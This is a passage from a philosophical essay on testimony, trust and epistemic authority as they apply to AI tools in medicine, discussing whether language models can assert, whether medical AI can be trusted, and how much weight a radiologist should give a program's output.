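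Nickel is not fully convinced by the assurance view, and gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students took his word because he was experienced, journals had vetted his work and he had a reputation to lose. Nickel concludes that in fields with high standards, such as science, people should also make substantial independent checks, and so rely less on assurance.

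An assurance is useful to a reviewer mainly because it gives the person making it a motive to be careful and gives the reviewer someone to question later. If the reviewer knows that two sources have the same record on similar cases, an assurance from one of them doesn't make its verdict more likely to be right.

### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig drew a related distinction, between good informants and sources of information, while asking why people have a concept of knowledge. He imagined a simple society whose members need true beliefs to survive and have to get many of them from each other. They would need to recognise a *good informant*, someone who is likely to be right, willing to share what they know, and identifiable as both. A neighbour up a tree who can see whether a predator is coming would qualify. A *source of information* is anything we can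 learn from, such as a clock, a barometer or a tree stump.

People, like instruments, can be sources of information. In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker imagines a friend coming home from a match with a sunburned nose, from which she learns that it was sunny. She then imagines overhearing him mutter at the front door that he forgot the sun cream, and finally overhearing him say so to a companion. She learns from him in all three cases, and in the last he is testifying, but not to her. He becomes her informant only when he tells *her* that it was sunny.

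Craig thought that relying on informants has an ethical side, because we treat them as "subjects with a common purpose" and not as objects from which to extract true beliefs. Fricker illustrates this by changing the story of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his habits. Suppose that a neighbour asks Kant the time instead, and Kant reads it off a watch that he knows is unreliable and doesn't say so. The neighbour then has a reason to resent him, even if the error is only a few minutes.

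Ernest Sosa thinks the difference between testimony and instruments matters little for knowledge. Freiman and Miller (2020) explain in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that he counts knowledge from testimony as a form of instrumental knowledge. In his view, speakers and instruments both give us knowledge by indicating the truth with law-like regularity, and language is itself a technology for communicating. People also rely on a satellite navigation device much as they rely on a passer-by, with little idea of how it works and without first inferring that it is reliable.

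Freiman and Miller reply that testimony in general isn't reliable, since people say many false things. This is not a strong reply, because Sosa could restrict the claim to particular speakers on particular subjects. A radiologist can be reliable about bleeding even if testimony in general is unreliable.

Their other, more interesting reply is that Sosa's perfectly reliable instrument doesn't exist, and that real instruments become reliable because people compare and adjust them. Early thermometers filled with water or mercury gave the same reading at 0 and 100 degrees but different readings in a lukewarm bath, and scientists had to work out which to correct. Even today, standard time comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, because no single clock keeps a perfectly stable rate. Sosa could accept this and still say that the person reading the clock only needs it to be reliable.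 But because people make instruments reliable, reading one usually involves taking somebody's word as well. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies on the people who calibrated it, and a radiologist who uses a program relies on the people who tested it.

### What a colleague offers beyond a reading

The second radiologist who says "that's calcium" gives the first one more than a verdict. She gives *assurance* by vouching for it. She can give *reasons on request*, such as the shape of the spot or an old scan that shows the same thing. She can give *notice of her limits* by saying that the image is blurred or that the case needs a specialist. If she changes her mind an hour later, she can call back with a *correction*. She also has *answerability*, meaning that she has to explain herself if she was careless.

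These five benefits don't always come together, and some have little to do with trust. Ordinary medical and court documents offer different mixtures of them:

| | Thermometer | Laboratory report signed by a pathologist | Bare risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | The maker vouches for the model's accuracy, not for this reading | The pathologist vouches for this result | The developers vouch for rates in groups, not for this person |
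| Reasons on request | None | The doctor can phone and ask | None, unless the developers publish the formula |
| Notice of limits | An error message at most | A comment, for example that the sample is too small | None |
| Correction | Someone has to recalibrate or replace it | The laboratory can issue an amended report | Someone has to notice a wrong entry and recalculate |
| Answerability | The maker, and whoever maintains it | The pathologist and the laboratory | The developers for the tool, the judge for the decision |

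A thermometer meets few of the criteria on this list, but people don't mind because its readings are easy to check. A nurse who doubts a reading can take another with a different thermometer, so reasons and assurances would add very little.

A laboratory report combines a reading with a person's word. A machine may have measured the sodium in the blood, but the pathologist who signs the report vouches for the result, including the handling of the sample and the condition of the machine, and the doctor who receives it takes the pathologist's word for these things. Sometimes the laboratory as a whole may be the informant. Miranda Fricker argues that a group can testify if its members jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy on the subject. In her view, a group without that commitment is only a source of information, however useful.

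A bare risk score is much harder to question. If the developers say that 30% of people with a certain score miss a court date, they are giving testimony only about the group. The judge infers that *this* defendant has a 30% chance of missing court by treating the defendant as a typical member of the group, and can't shift responsibility to the developers if there was an obvious reason not to. The PSA printout is better than a bare score because its published formula and list of past events provide some reasons and let the judge correct wrong entries, but it still contains no assurance about the individual.

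### Programs that answer in sentences

Language models, which are programs that generate text using patterns from a huge amount of human writing, are harder to classify. When a doctor types a question into a chatbot built on one, the reply comes in sentences, often with reasons and a warning about uncertainty. The doctor can ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake and get a revised answer. So a chatbot seems at first to supply reasons, notice of limits and correction. Whether it can also give an assurance depends on whether it can assert anything.

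Automated announcements raised this question before chatbots did. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller discuss, calls them "fake testimony". She says that thermometers and fuel gauges don't testify, and that a recorded voice at an airport only seems to. But she thinks a passenger who learns that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe the departure time, because the announcement passes on something known.

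Freiman and Miller think machine output that works like testimony under some conditions deserves more than a dismissive label. They call it *quasi-testimony* and list four ways in which it differs from human testimony. It isn't playful or imaginative. It follows a script and is restricted to one context. Its errors are different, because a small mistake in the input can cause a big one in the output, and automatic checks look for irregularities but don't test whether the data make sense. Finally, machines lack the moral worth that people have.

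The first two differences are weaker now that chatbots write jokes and stories and can move from a drug dose to a tax return in the same conversation. The difference in errors still matters to a reviewer, who can't assume that a program will go wrong where a colleague would. The last difference is about what the speaker is, so more fluent output wouldn't remove it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to make assertions. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. With further training to give correct answers or stick to given sources, it may meet the first, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that it still fails the second.

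Users often give chatbots bad ratings, complain and switch to a competitor. These sanctions seem to fall on the company, which loses the customer, rather than on the chatbot. The developer may retrain the model as a result, but that is like adjusting a faulty thermometer, which isn't a sanction against the thermometer.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider *proxy assertions*, which an AI system generates on behalf of a person. Much of the AI use in hospitals fits this description. If a model drafts a report and a radiologist reads and signs it, the radiologist has made the assertions in it, and other doctors can question her about them. A patient who asks a chatbot the same question at home gets similar sentences, but no clinician has signed them.

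Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. Many writers think the matter is simple: assertion requires beliefs and intentions, and language models don't have them. Almotahari finds this unsatisfying. An opponent could grant it, call the output "quasi-assertion", and insist that people gain knowledge from it in the same way. The argument therefore has to show that the *way* of passing on knowledge is different. It runs roughly as follows:

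1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly.
2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. That requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
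6. So present language models can't assert.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Almotahari argues that respect within a joint project creates an obligation to return it. If you shape what you say around my purposes and I ignore yours, I am free riding on your effort. So if a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same respect. Almotahari holds that they don't, and concludes that the model has no such respect for them. Calling the model's state "quasi-respect" wouldn't help, because a state that creates no obligation can't serve the same function as respect.

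Anyone who thinks we might owe something to a language model can reverse this argument. The argument also relies on Almotahari's narrow use of "assertion" to mean a particular way of passing on knowledge as part of a shared inquiry. Almotahari acknowledges this and allows that others may use the word more broadly. People who disagree about whether chatbots assert may therefore agree about everything a doctor needs to know.

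Almotahari mentions the possibility that language models, if they don't assert, are like reliable clocks. But some animal signals don't fit comfortably into either of Craig's two categories, and Almotahari suggests that these signals may be a better model for what chatbots do. Unlike a sunburned nose, a bird's alarm call is in some sense meant for other birds, but nobody would ask the bird to justify it.

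The comparison with an airport announcement is misleading in one respect, because the announcement passes on what somebody at the airline knows about when the plane leaves. When a chatbot answers a question about an unusual combination of drugs, it may be repeating what a pharmacologist wrote, or it may have produced a sentence that nobody has checked. The two answers can look exactly alike. A doctor who can't trace the answer to a person has to judge it by how often such answers turn out to be right.

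### When the answer comes with reasons

Many chatbots also display a series of steps, which developers call a *chain of thought*, before the answer. A typical line might describe the model as reconsidering an earlier assumption. Generating these steps can make the final answer more accurate, but they may not be a true record of how the program reached it. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written, or a label such as "analysing".

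In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display invites people to defer to the program. Their paper is conceptual and draws on other people's experiments. In their account, the displayed steps make the program look able to reason, and people then defer to it if they also believe it is cleverer or better informed than they are. They don't think humanlike language alone produces deference, since there are many humans we wouldn't ask to calculate a dose. Users may then assume that a program that is good at one task is good at similar tasks, but a program that detects pneumonia well may be poor at detecting rarer lung diseases.

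They compare a chatbot with a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take. The owner soon learns to add ten minutes, because the clock shows the error every time. Users often can't see a chatbot's errors unless they check, and few do. According to Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people shown a Google AI summary above their search results click a link to check it against the source.

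In one medical study, clinicians saw AI outputs with several kinds of explanation, and many didn't notice when two explanations stressed opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said that "the model must know something I don't". Other work found that specific explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, however, experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, while explanations increased automation bias among lay people. This suggests that explanations are most likely to mislead people who can't judge the reasons for themselves.

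Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking AI models to explain their outputs. They prefer evidence from clinical studies, and compare the models to drugs, which doctors can prescribe responsibly without knowing exactly how the drugs work. In effect, this treats a model as an instrument with a known error rate.

The recommendation seems too broad. If a chatbot's explanation is that an old scan shows the same spot, the radiologist can check the old scan. The explanation is then useful even if it has nothing to do with how the program arrived at "calcium", because it directs her to evidence she can assess. An explanation she can't check gives her only the impression of a reason. A colleague's reasons can mislead in the same way, but a colleague who invents them has done something wrong and may have to answer for it.

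### Relying on the adviser one trusts less

People don't always take advice from the source they trust more. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some explanations were correct, and others contained typical student misconceptions.

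The interviews had three phases. In the first, the students compared explanations without labels. In the second, they saw labels that were either accurate or swapped, with AI explanations labelled as human and human ones as AI. In the third, students who had seen accurate labels saw swapped ones, and vice versa. Each time, they chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and thought aloud.

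The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people had experience and knew where students struggle. But the students avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to make things up and to be bad at mathematics, and used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another admitted to using it more than was probably wise, because nobody would judge the questions.

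The study had only eight volunteers from one field, so it can't show how common this pattern is, and it relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. The pattern is still easy to believe, and it follows from the difference between an informant and an instrument. A teaching assistant who can respond to your needs and vouch for an answer can also think less of you for asking. For the same reason, a junior doctor may put off calling the radiologist at three in the morning and ask a program instead. Pal and colleagues conclude that making AI more accurate or easier to understand may not reduce overreliance if people use it because it is private and always available. They suggest that a chatbot should help students put their question to a person, for example by drafting it for them.

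The students also said that citations would make them less reluctant to trust AI over human experts. Citations are a good way to give reasons on request because they lead to someone who made the claim and can answer for it, but only readers who open them get this benefit.

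## Whether an automated system can be trusted

If trusting a radiologist means counting on her goodwill, her commitments or her response to being needed, then a program that marks bleeds on scans doesn't seem to be something anyone can trust. The philosopher Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, accepts this and adds a warning about patients. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone takes more than relying on them. It also takes an expectation that they have a suitable motive, such as goodwill, or an obligation that we could blame them for breaking.
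2. Medical AI systems have no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame them.
3. So they can be reliable, but they can't be trustworthy and we can't trust them.
4. If they come to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them.
5. Patients will then rely on AI systems in matters where they used to trust doctors, so there will be less trust in their care.

### Motives and obligations

Hatherley contrasts a thief who relies on a homeowner's Monday routine with a patient in pain who trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Many accounts of trust explain the difference by what the patient expects of the doctor's motives. Hardin's account requires that the trusted person take our interests as her own. He wrote that he might rely heavily on a "fully programmed automaton" that served his interests, but wouldn't trust it in the usual sense.

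Hatherley also argues that blaming an AI system would make no sense. If its wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI system is like trusting the sun to rise. This comparison goes too far, because nobody designed the sun or is responsible for it.

Hatherley also claims that when a patient trusts a doctor to do something and the doctor knows it, the doctor normally has an obligation to do it. There are exceptions, such as when a patient trusts a dermatologist to pull out wisdom teeth. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, rejects the claim altogether, using a case about a doctor and a patient who are both Jehovah's Witnesses. The patient will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it and trusts the doctor not to tell his wife, an atheist, that a transfusion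 was possible. The doctor keeps quiet and the patient dies. Hatherley's claim implies that the doctor had a moral obligation to keep quiet, which Mainz finds implausible.

Many doctors would say that there was such an obligation, but they would trace it to the duty of confidentiality rather than to this patient's trust. So Mainz seems right that trust doesn't create obligations by itself. But this does little to show that a program can be trusted, because Hatherley can give up the claim that obligations come from trust and still hold that we trust only things that can have obligations. A doctor has duties even to an unconscious patient who trusts nobody, while a program has none.

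### Intentions built into a program

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, sort the replies to sceptics like Hatherley by what they add to reliance. One group, which includes *Intentional machines* (2022), credits AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. *Intentional machines* argues that designers' intentions are present in the systems they build, and that this makes trust in those systems conceptually plausible. It recommends assessing a system's intentions alongside its reliability and competence.

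The intentions of a program's makers matter to a radiologist. A company may build a program to move scans with likely bleeds to the front of the queue, where a false alarm does little harm, or to give a second opinion, where it does more. A doctor who doesn't know which purpose the makers intended can easily misread a flag. But the intentions belong to the makers, and the program only reflects them. If a company set its program to raise more alarms in order to sell follow-up scans, the company, not the program, would have betrayed the radiologist, since the program would have worked as intended.

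Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, gives a different reason to take talk of trust in automation seriously. We assess a bridge only as reliable or unreliable, but we assess an automated system's representations and inferences as correct or incorrect, much as we assess a person's. Nickel grants that this sort of trust may be thinner than trust between people, but doesn't think it is obviously thinner than trust in institutions. However, being incorrect isn't the same as letting someone down. A pocket calculator with a faulty chip gives incorrect answers, but its user can't sensibly hold the calculator responsible for them.

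### Trust as no longer checking

Other critics think Hatherley starts from the wrong idea of trust. Mainz points to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's account of trust, which covers trust between agents and not only between persons. On this account, an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Mainz takes no position on whether this reduces trust to reliability. Coeckelbergh's account makes trustworthiness depend too much on what people believe. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients presumably believed she would do what psychiatrists are supposed to do, but she was not trustworthy.

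Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò define trust without moral content. One agent has *simple trust* in another when it is willing to rely on the other for some goal and plans to do so without seeking or using further information about the other's ability. They add *reflective trust*, which follows an assessment of the other's reliability, and *paradigmatic trust*, in which somebody stops assessing because earlier assessments went well. A radiologist has paradigmatic trust in a program if she compares its every flag with the scan for three months, finds the program good and then stops comparing.

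This account does not allow for betrayal. If the program fails, the radiologist gains only a reason to start checking again. The account also gives odd results for people. It implies that Kant's neighbours would have trusted him as soon as they stopped comparing his walks with their clocks, and that the senior radiologist in Stockholm who rereads every scan does not trust the trainees, however highly she thinks of them.

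A more recent paper by Ferrario (2025) approaches trustworthiness from the other direction. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that Ferrario's paper characterises an AI system by its technical function, a profile of the requirements it should meet, and a level that combines those requirements into one signal. The requirements work like contracts, an idea that comes from Hawley's account of trust as commitment. Two systems count as identical at a given time if they share all three features. Two programs that both look for bleeds are therefore different systems if one is less trustworthy than the other.

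The combined signal is meant to help people monitor the system, whereas simple trust means doing without monitoring. The two are compatible if one party monitors and another trusts, as when the hospital tracks the program's level so that the radiologist doesn't have to. But a program can meet a requirement without having committed to meeting it. If anyone has made a commitment of Hawley's kind here, it is the company or the hospital.

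### Ropes and ladders

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that we can trust a rope, the ground or a search engine in a sense that goes well beyond relying on it. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. You accept straight away that it will work, and you also tend to resist reopening the question. You can still reopen it, but only on stronger evidence than would ordinarily count against the belief.

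Nguyen noticed this kind of trust after another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen's opinion of the average driver's goodwill didn't change, and Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Similarly, beginning climbers can't put their worry aside even though they have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use and are already hanging from one. One training method has them jump off the wall repeatedly until they are bored.

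A rope has no goodwill towards us, so Nguyen needs another explanation for why its failure could feel like betrayal. Nguyen argues that we make the things we don't question part of how we think and act, as we do with our own hands and memory. When one of them fails, we feel alienated from something we took to be part of ourselves, which Nguyen counts as a kind of betrayal, or something close to it. This would explain why we are shocked when a car's steering fails but only annoyed when a bookshelf collapses. Danger also explains some of that difference, but Nguyen gives the further example of a computer mouse that starts behaving erratically, which endangers nobody.

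Nguyen also uses this idea to argue against accounts that explain betrayal in terms of broken commitments. If the university's payroll office fails to do its job, Nguyen may be furious but doesn't feel betrayed, because Nguyen was never that close to the office.

Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude describes well how people come to use their phones, and probably how some doctors come to use software. But it leaves out the complaint that someone has when another person lets them down. A radiologist who forgets a patient's name can be upset with her memory, but her memory doesn't owe her an explanation. Nguyen accepts this, saying explicitly that objects are not open to moral criticism and treating the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside those that only agents can receive. In Nguyen's view, all these forms let us extend our agency by drawing other people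 and things into it.

Jonathan Tallant's position lies between Nguyen's and Hatherley's. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* (2019), Tallant argues that people really do trust ladders to hold their weight, and that this is a problem for the orthodox view. He considers this trust a mistake, however, because it treats the ladder as if it had features that only agents have. Someone who falls off may feel betrayed, but that feeling is also mistaken.

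Hatherley doesn't distinguish the claim that AI systems can't be trustworthy from the claim that we can't trust them. The unqualified psychiatrist's patients trusted someone who didn't deserve it, and people can make the same mistake about a program. Designers may encourage this mistake. Nickel cites a review that collects advice on making automation seem trustworthy, including making it more polite and humanlike and paying attention to the chin shape of animated characters.

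### The people behind the system

Trust in a machine may actually be trust in the people responsible for it. Nguyen attributes this view to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who holds that if my phone fails me, I really feel betrayed by the company that made it. Nickel describes trust in engineering as "linear but indirect", since people use a bridge or a heart monitor and presume that engineers they have never met designed it with care. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing. The disaster damaged confidence in the whole profession. After more recent failures, such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people have also distrusted companies and government regulators.

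On this view, betrayal through a machine is ordinary betrayal. If a company knew its program missed small bleeds and hid the results, it has betrayed the hospitals that bought the program. Nickel still has two doubts about reducing trust in automation to trust in engineers. First, the radiologist relies on what the program does with a particular scan, and no engineer takes part in that. Second, engineers also design buses and bannisters, so the view doesn't explain why people talk about trust more readily when a system is automated.

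Nguyen objects that makers may not understand what they built. Some machine-learning systems have inner workings that nobody can follow, including the people who trained them. Sometimes we also need to know about the object itself rather than its maker. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope asks what has happened to it since it was made, not whether the manufacturer meant well.

The objection about understanding is weaker than it looks, because a company that can't explain why its program marked a spot on a scan can still commit itself to testing the program on realistic scans, publishing the results and warning customers about faults. The point about the rope is stronger. A program that did well in its makers' tests may do worse after a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients. The makers may never hear of this, so the hospital has to watch for it.

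*Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) extends Hawley's account of trust to medical institutions. Hawley thought that we could do without the distinction between trust and reliance when we talk about groups, but De Proost and Pozzi disagree. One of their examples is an algorithm that American hospitals widely used to allocate care to patients with complex conditions, and that referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. A Black patient may believe that a hospital using such an algorithm has a commitment to treat her fairly, but not rely on it to do so, which is what Hawley means by distrust. De Proost and Pozzi criticise people who treat this distrust as a problem with the patients, when the more important question is whether the hospital deserves trust.

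Hatherley could agree with all of this, because Hatherley's argument is only about trust between people. The best reply to the comparison with the sun is therefore that the people and institutions behind a program have commitments, even though the program itself has none.

Nickel has also proposed a compromise. In Durán and Pozzi's summary, users trust a system by giving it discretion over a task. They expect it to perform properly, but the designers bear the responsibility. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that a panel of experts settled on a similar minimal definition of trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific healthcare task. The panel also agreed that people who trust a system become vulnerable to betrayal, and that only warranted trust should be encouraged.

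*Trust in engineering* suggests two conditions for warranted trust. The first is that the user would consider the reasons that influenced the system relevant and strong, given her own interests, if she knew them. Nickel gives the example of a recruiter who values diversity and uses software that ignores applicants' sex, age and name. If she thinks diversity requires affirmative action, the software works against her values, however well it sorts applications. The second condition is that she has grounds to expect good performance, such as her own experience, her colleagues' judgement or the designers' commitment to her interests. A bleed detector that reacts to a surgical clip fails the first condition on that scan, even if its record satisfies the second.

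### Whether patients end up with less trust

Hatherley's warning depends on AI systems becoming more than tools. Patients already rely on stethoscopes and thermometers without trusting the doctor who interprets the results any less. But if a system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, Hatherley thinks doctors will be obliged to align their judgements with it. Such systems are introduced largely to reduce human error, and they can't do that if doctors always prefer their own opinion.

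People don't have to defer to an automated system in every case just because it is better on average. The best program in Stockholm found more bleeds than the on-call radiologists, but when it flagged a bleed and they disagreed, it was usually wrong.

Even complete deference to a system needn't reduce patients' trust in their doctor. Doctors already defer to the laboratory about blood sodium, and patients don't trust them any less. Patients still count on the doctor to order the right test, notice a result that makes no sense and tell them the truth about it. Hatherley's warning applies best where the doctor only passes on what the system produced.

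The interviews in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* also give some reason to doubt Hatherley's conclusion. The researchers found that patients' trust in AI depended on good past experiences with healthcare professionals, trust in their expertise, and their accountability. One man explained his attitude by listing his hernia operation, new knee joint and shoulder treatment, each at a different hospital. Trust in the staff seems to have extended to the technology, whereas Hatherley expects reliance on the technology to displace trust in the staff. But these patients still had professionals to hold accountable, so the interviews can't show how they would feel if there were none.

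An automated system can also weaken a doctor's trust in a patient. Durán and Pozzi discuss NarxCare, a system widely used in the United States that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The score can affect whether a doctor believes what a patient says about pain. A patient whose doctor stops believing her because of the score has good reason to trust that doctor less, even if the doctor makes every decision. This is a more convincing example of the harm that worries Hatherley than a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis from a machine.

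Public bodies and technology companies often describe the problem as a "public trust deficit" and try to close it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim. Trust can leave people vulnerable, and asking for it draws attention away from what would justify it, so they consider such appeals ineffective at best and possibly dangerous. They would start with reliance, backed by strong, enforceable regulation that deals with problems and imbalances of power as they arise. The institutions might then earn trust.

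Their proposal resembles Baier's example of a shop where customers rely on the security guards before they can trust anybody again. Patients then have to trust the regulator, whose work they can't check either. But a regulator can at least make commitments, and a court or a parliament can make it answer for breaking them.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to restate each position without the disputed word. If we drop the word "trust", Hatherley's claim is that AI systems have no motives and that nobody can sensibly blame them. Nguyen's is that people often stop questioning the things they use, and feel a particular kind of shock when those things fail. Goldberg's is that we can hold designers to account. These claims are all compatible. Nguyen says so, and cares more about describing this unquestioning attitude than about who gets to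 use the word.

Mainz goes further with a "so what" objection. He argues that if trust requires motives, a statistical model obviously can't be trustworthy, and that complaining about this is like complaining that your vintage sports car doesn't love you back. We mostly care whether the model's outputs are accurate and consistent, though Mainz adds that we should also care about bias.

Whether a program has commitments matters because a committed colleague admits her limits and corrects her mistakes. If a program has no commitments, somebody has to make sure that its limits are disclosed and its mistakes corrected, even if it was accurate last year.

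People also disagree about how the word "trust" affects those who hear it. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Hatherley prefers the term "reliable AI". *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes a proposal to speak of doctors' "confidence" in AI, meaning a belief that what has happened before will happen again. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that trust helps people to overcome vulnerability only if the trusted party can respond to it. On this view, institutions and even animals may be able to respond, but narrow AI systems can't, so we should trust those who can respond and whom we can hold responsible.

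On the other side, Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that if we can't trust software, we can't *distrust* it either. We can only decline to rely on it, which is a much milder criticism. This is a real drawback, but De Proost and Pozzi show how to avoid most of it, since patients can distrust the hospital that chose the software. Finding out which vocabulary misleads people less takes experiments, not conceptual analysis.

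Applied to the scan case, the accounts suggest different attitudes to the program's mark, and different reactions if the program turns out to be wrong:

| Account | Attitude to the mark | Reaction if the program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hatherley | Give it the weight that the program's record supports | Blame may fall on the doctor, the hospital or the designers, never on the program |
| Ferrario, Loi and Viganò | Act on it without further checks on the program, if earlier checks went well | Start checking again |
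| Nguyen | Accept it by default, unless there is a strong reason to question it | Something like the shock of a failing memory |
| Tallant | Go by the record, and regard any trust in the program as a mistake | Disappointment, since a feeling of betrayal would be mistaken |
| Trust in makers and institutions | Ask whether they tested the program properly on patients like this one | A complaint against whoever failed to do so |

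In practice, the radiologist can have reason to recheck the images on all of these accounts. She has already read the scan as normal, which is reason enough to question the mark even on Nguyen's account. Nguyen gives the example of a friend you trust on film trivia. You can doubt what the friend says about the cast of one film and still trust the friend about the rest. Nobody in the debate thinks that the program deserves blame if the mark is wrong, or that its record is irrelevant.

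The disagreement matters more when the program marks nothing, because a radiologist on her fortieth scan of the night who has stopped questioning it may then look less carefully. Even the best program in Stockholm missed some bleeds. Nguyen thinks we couldn't function without an unquestioning attitude to most of the things we use, but he also warns against adopting it too readily towards new technology. It is the wrong attitude for a reviewer to take towards the program's output, because her job is to question that output. She can reasonably take it towards the software that displays the images, since she couldn't get through a shift if she kept wondering whether each scan belonged to the right patient.

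## How much weight an output deserves

A radiologist who questions a program's mark still has to decide how much weight to give it relative to her own reading. Philosophers have discussed the same problem about human experts. They call a source an *epistemic authority* for you if it is in a much better position than you to find the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

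*Preemption* means letting an authority's verdict replace your own reasons. On the *total evidence view*, the verdict is a strong reason that you should weigh together with your own.

### Replacing your own reasons

The idea of preemption comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in 2012. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority knows she is in a hurry and could be fined, but she doesn't weigh the hurry against the red light or count the fine as a further reason to stop. Similarly, a patient who treats a doctor as an authority adopts the diagnosis without weighing it against his own theory.

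Zagzebski's main support for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which Raz first made about selling shares. Suppose all you know about a financial adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than you do. You could make up your own mind each time and give her opinion some extra weight whenever you disagree. You would then make mistakes at her rate when that weight changed your decision, and at your own higher rate when it didn't. To do as well as she does, you would have to follow her every time.

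Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only about 75% of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the flashes, they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

This argument applies even if the better judge is not a person. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's first cases are about relying on how someone else forms beliefs, not about taking that person's word. According to Baril's review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in the book's sense. So if the argument shows that a trainee should defer completely to a senior radiologist, it should show the same for a program with an equally good record.

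Some writers on medical AI have drawn similar conclusions. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses two examples. Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have an epistemic obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior AI system, though they worry that this would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and a program that classify the same patch of skin differently, each with similar confidence. They admit that it is hard to know how much weight the program deserves without knowing how it works, but they think deferring would seem reasonable because its developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts.

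That last reason is weaker than it looks. Training a program on several experts' opinions can even out mistakes that only one of them makes, but the program may learn the mistakes that they all make. The dermatologist may make those shared mistakes too if she had the same training as the experts.

### Weighing them instead

Lackey denies that the track-record argument supports preemption. Even if you should always follow an authority, you could do so by letting the authority's word always outweigh your other reasons. You would then be right just as often, without setting any of those reasons aside. Lackey also thinks you would do better to follow an authority except when you know the authority is wrong, which you can know only if you still use your other evidence.

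Zagzebski imagines that your physician prescribes a lifelong course of 4,000 pills an hour. You would be more sure that this was a bad idea than that the physician was a good guide to your health, so you would stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that you can reach this conclusion only by comparing the advice with what you already know, as the total evidence view recommends. Lackey seems right. A radiologist can discover that a program has marked a surgical clip only if she still weighs the mark against what she sees on the scan.

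People who defer completely to an authority also have no reason to collect other evidence or think about the question themselves, so they are poorly prepared if they later lose faith in it. A hospital that withdrew a faulty program would have this problem if its doctors had stopped forming their own opinions of the scans.

An authority may also lack information you have. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who planned a long flight as a trainee pilot. He carefully calculated a route and a height of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet, without giving reasons. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. That was probably sensible, but if he had just heard a storm warning for the instructor's route, he shouldn't have ignored it merely because the instructor was the better pilot.

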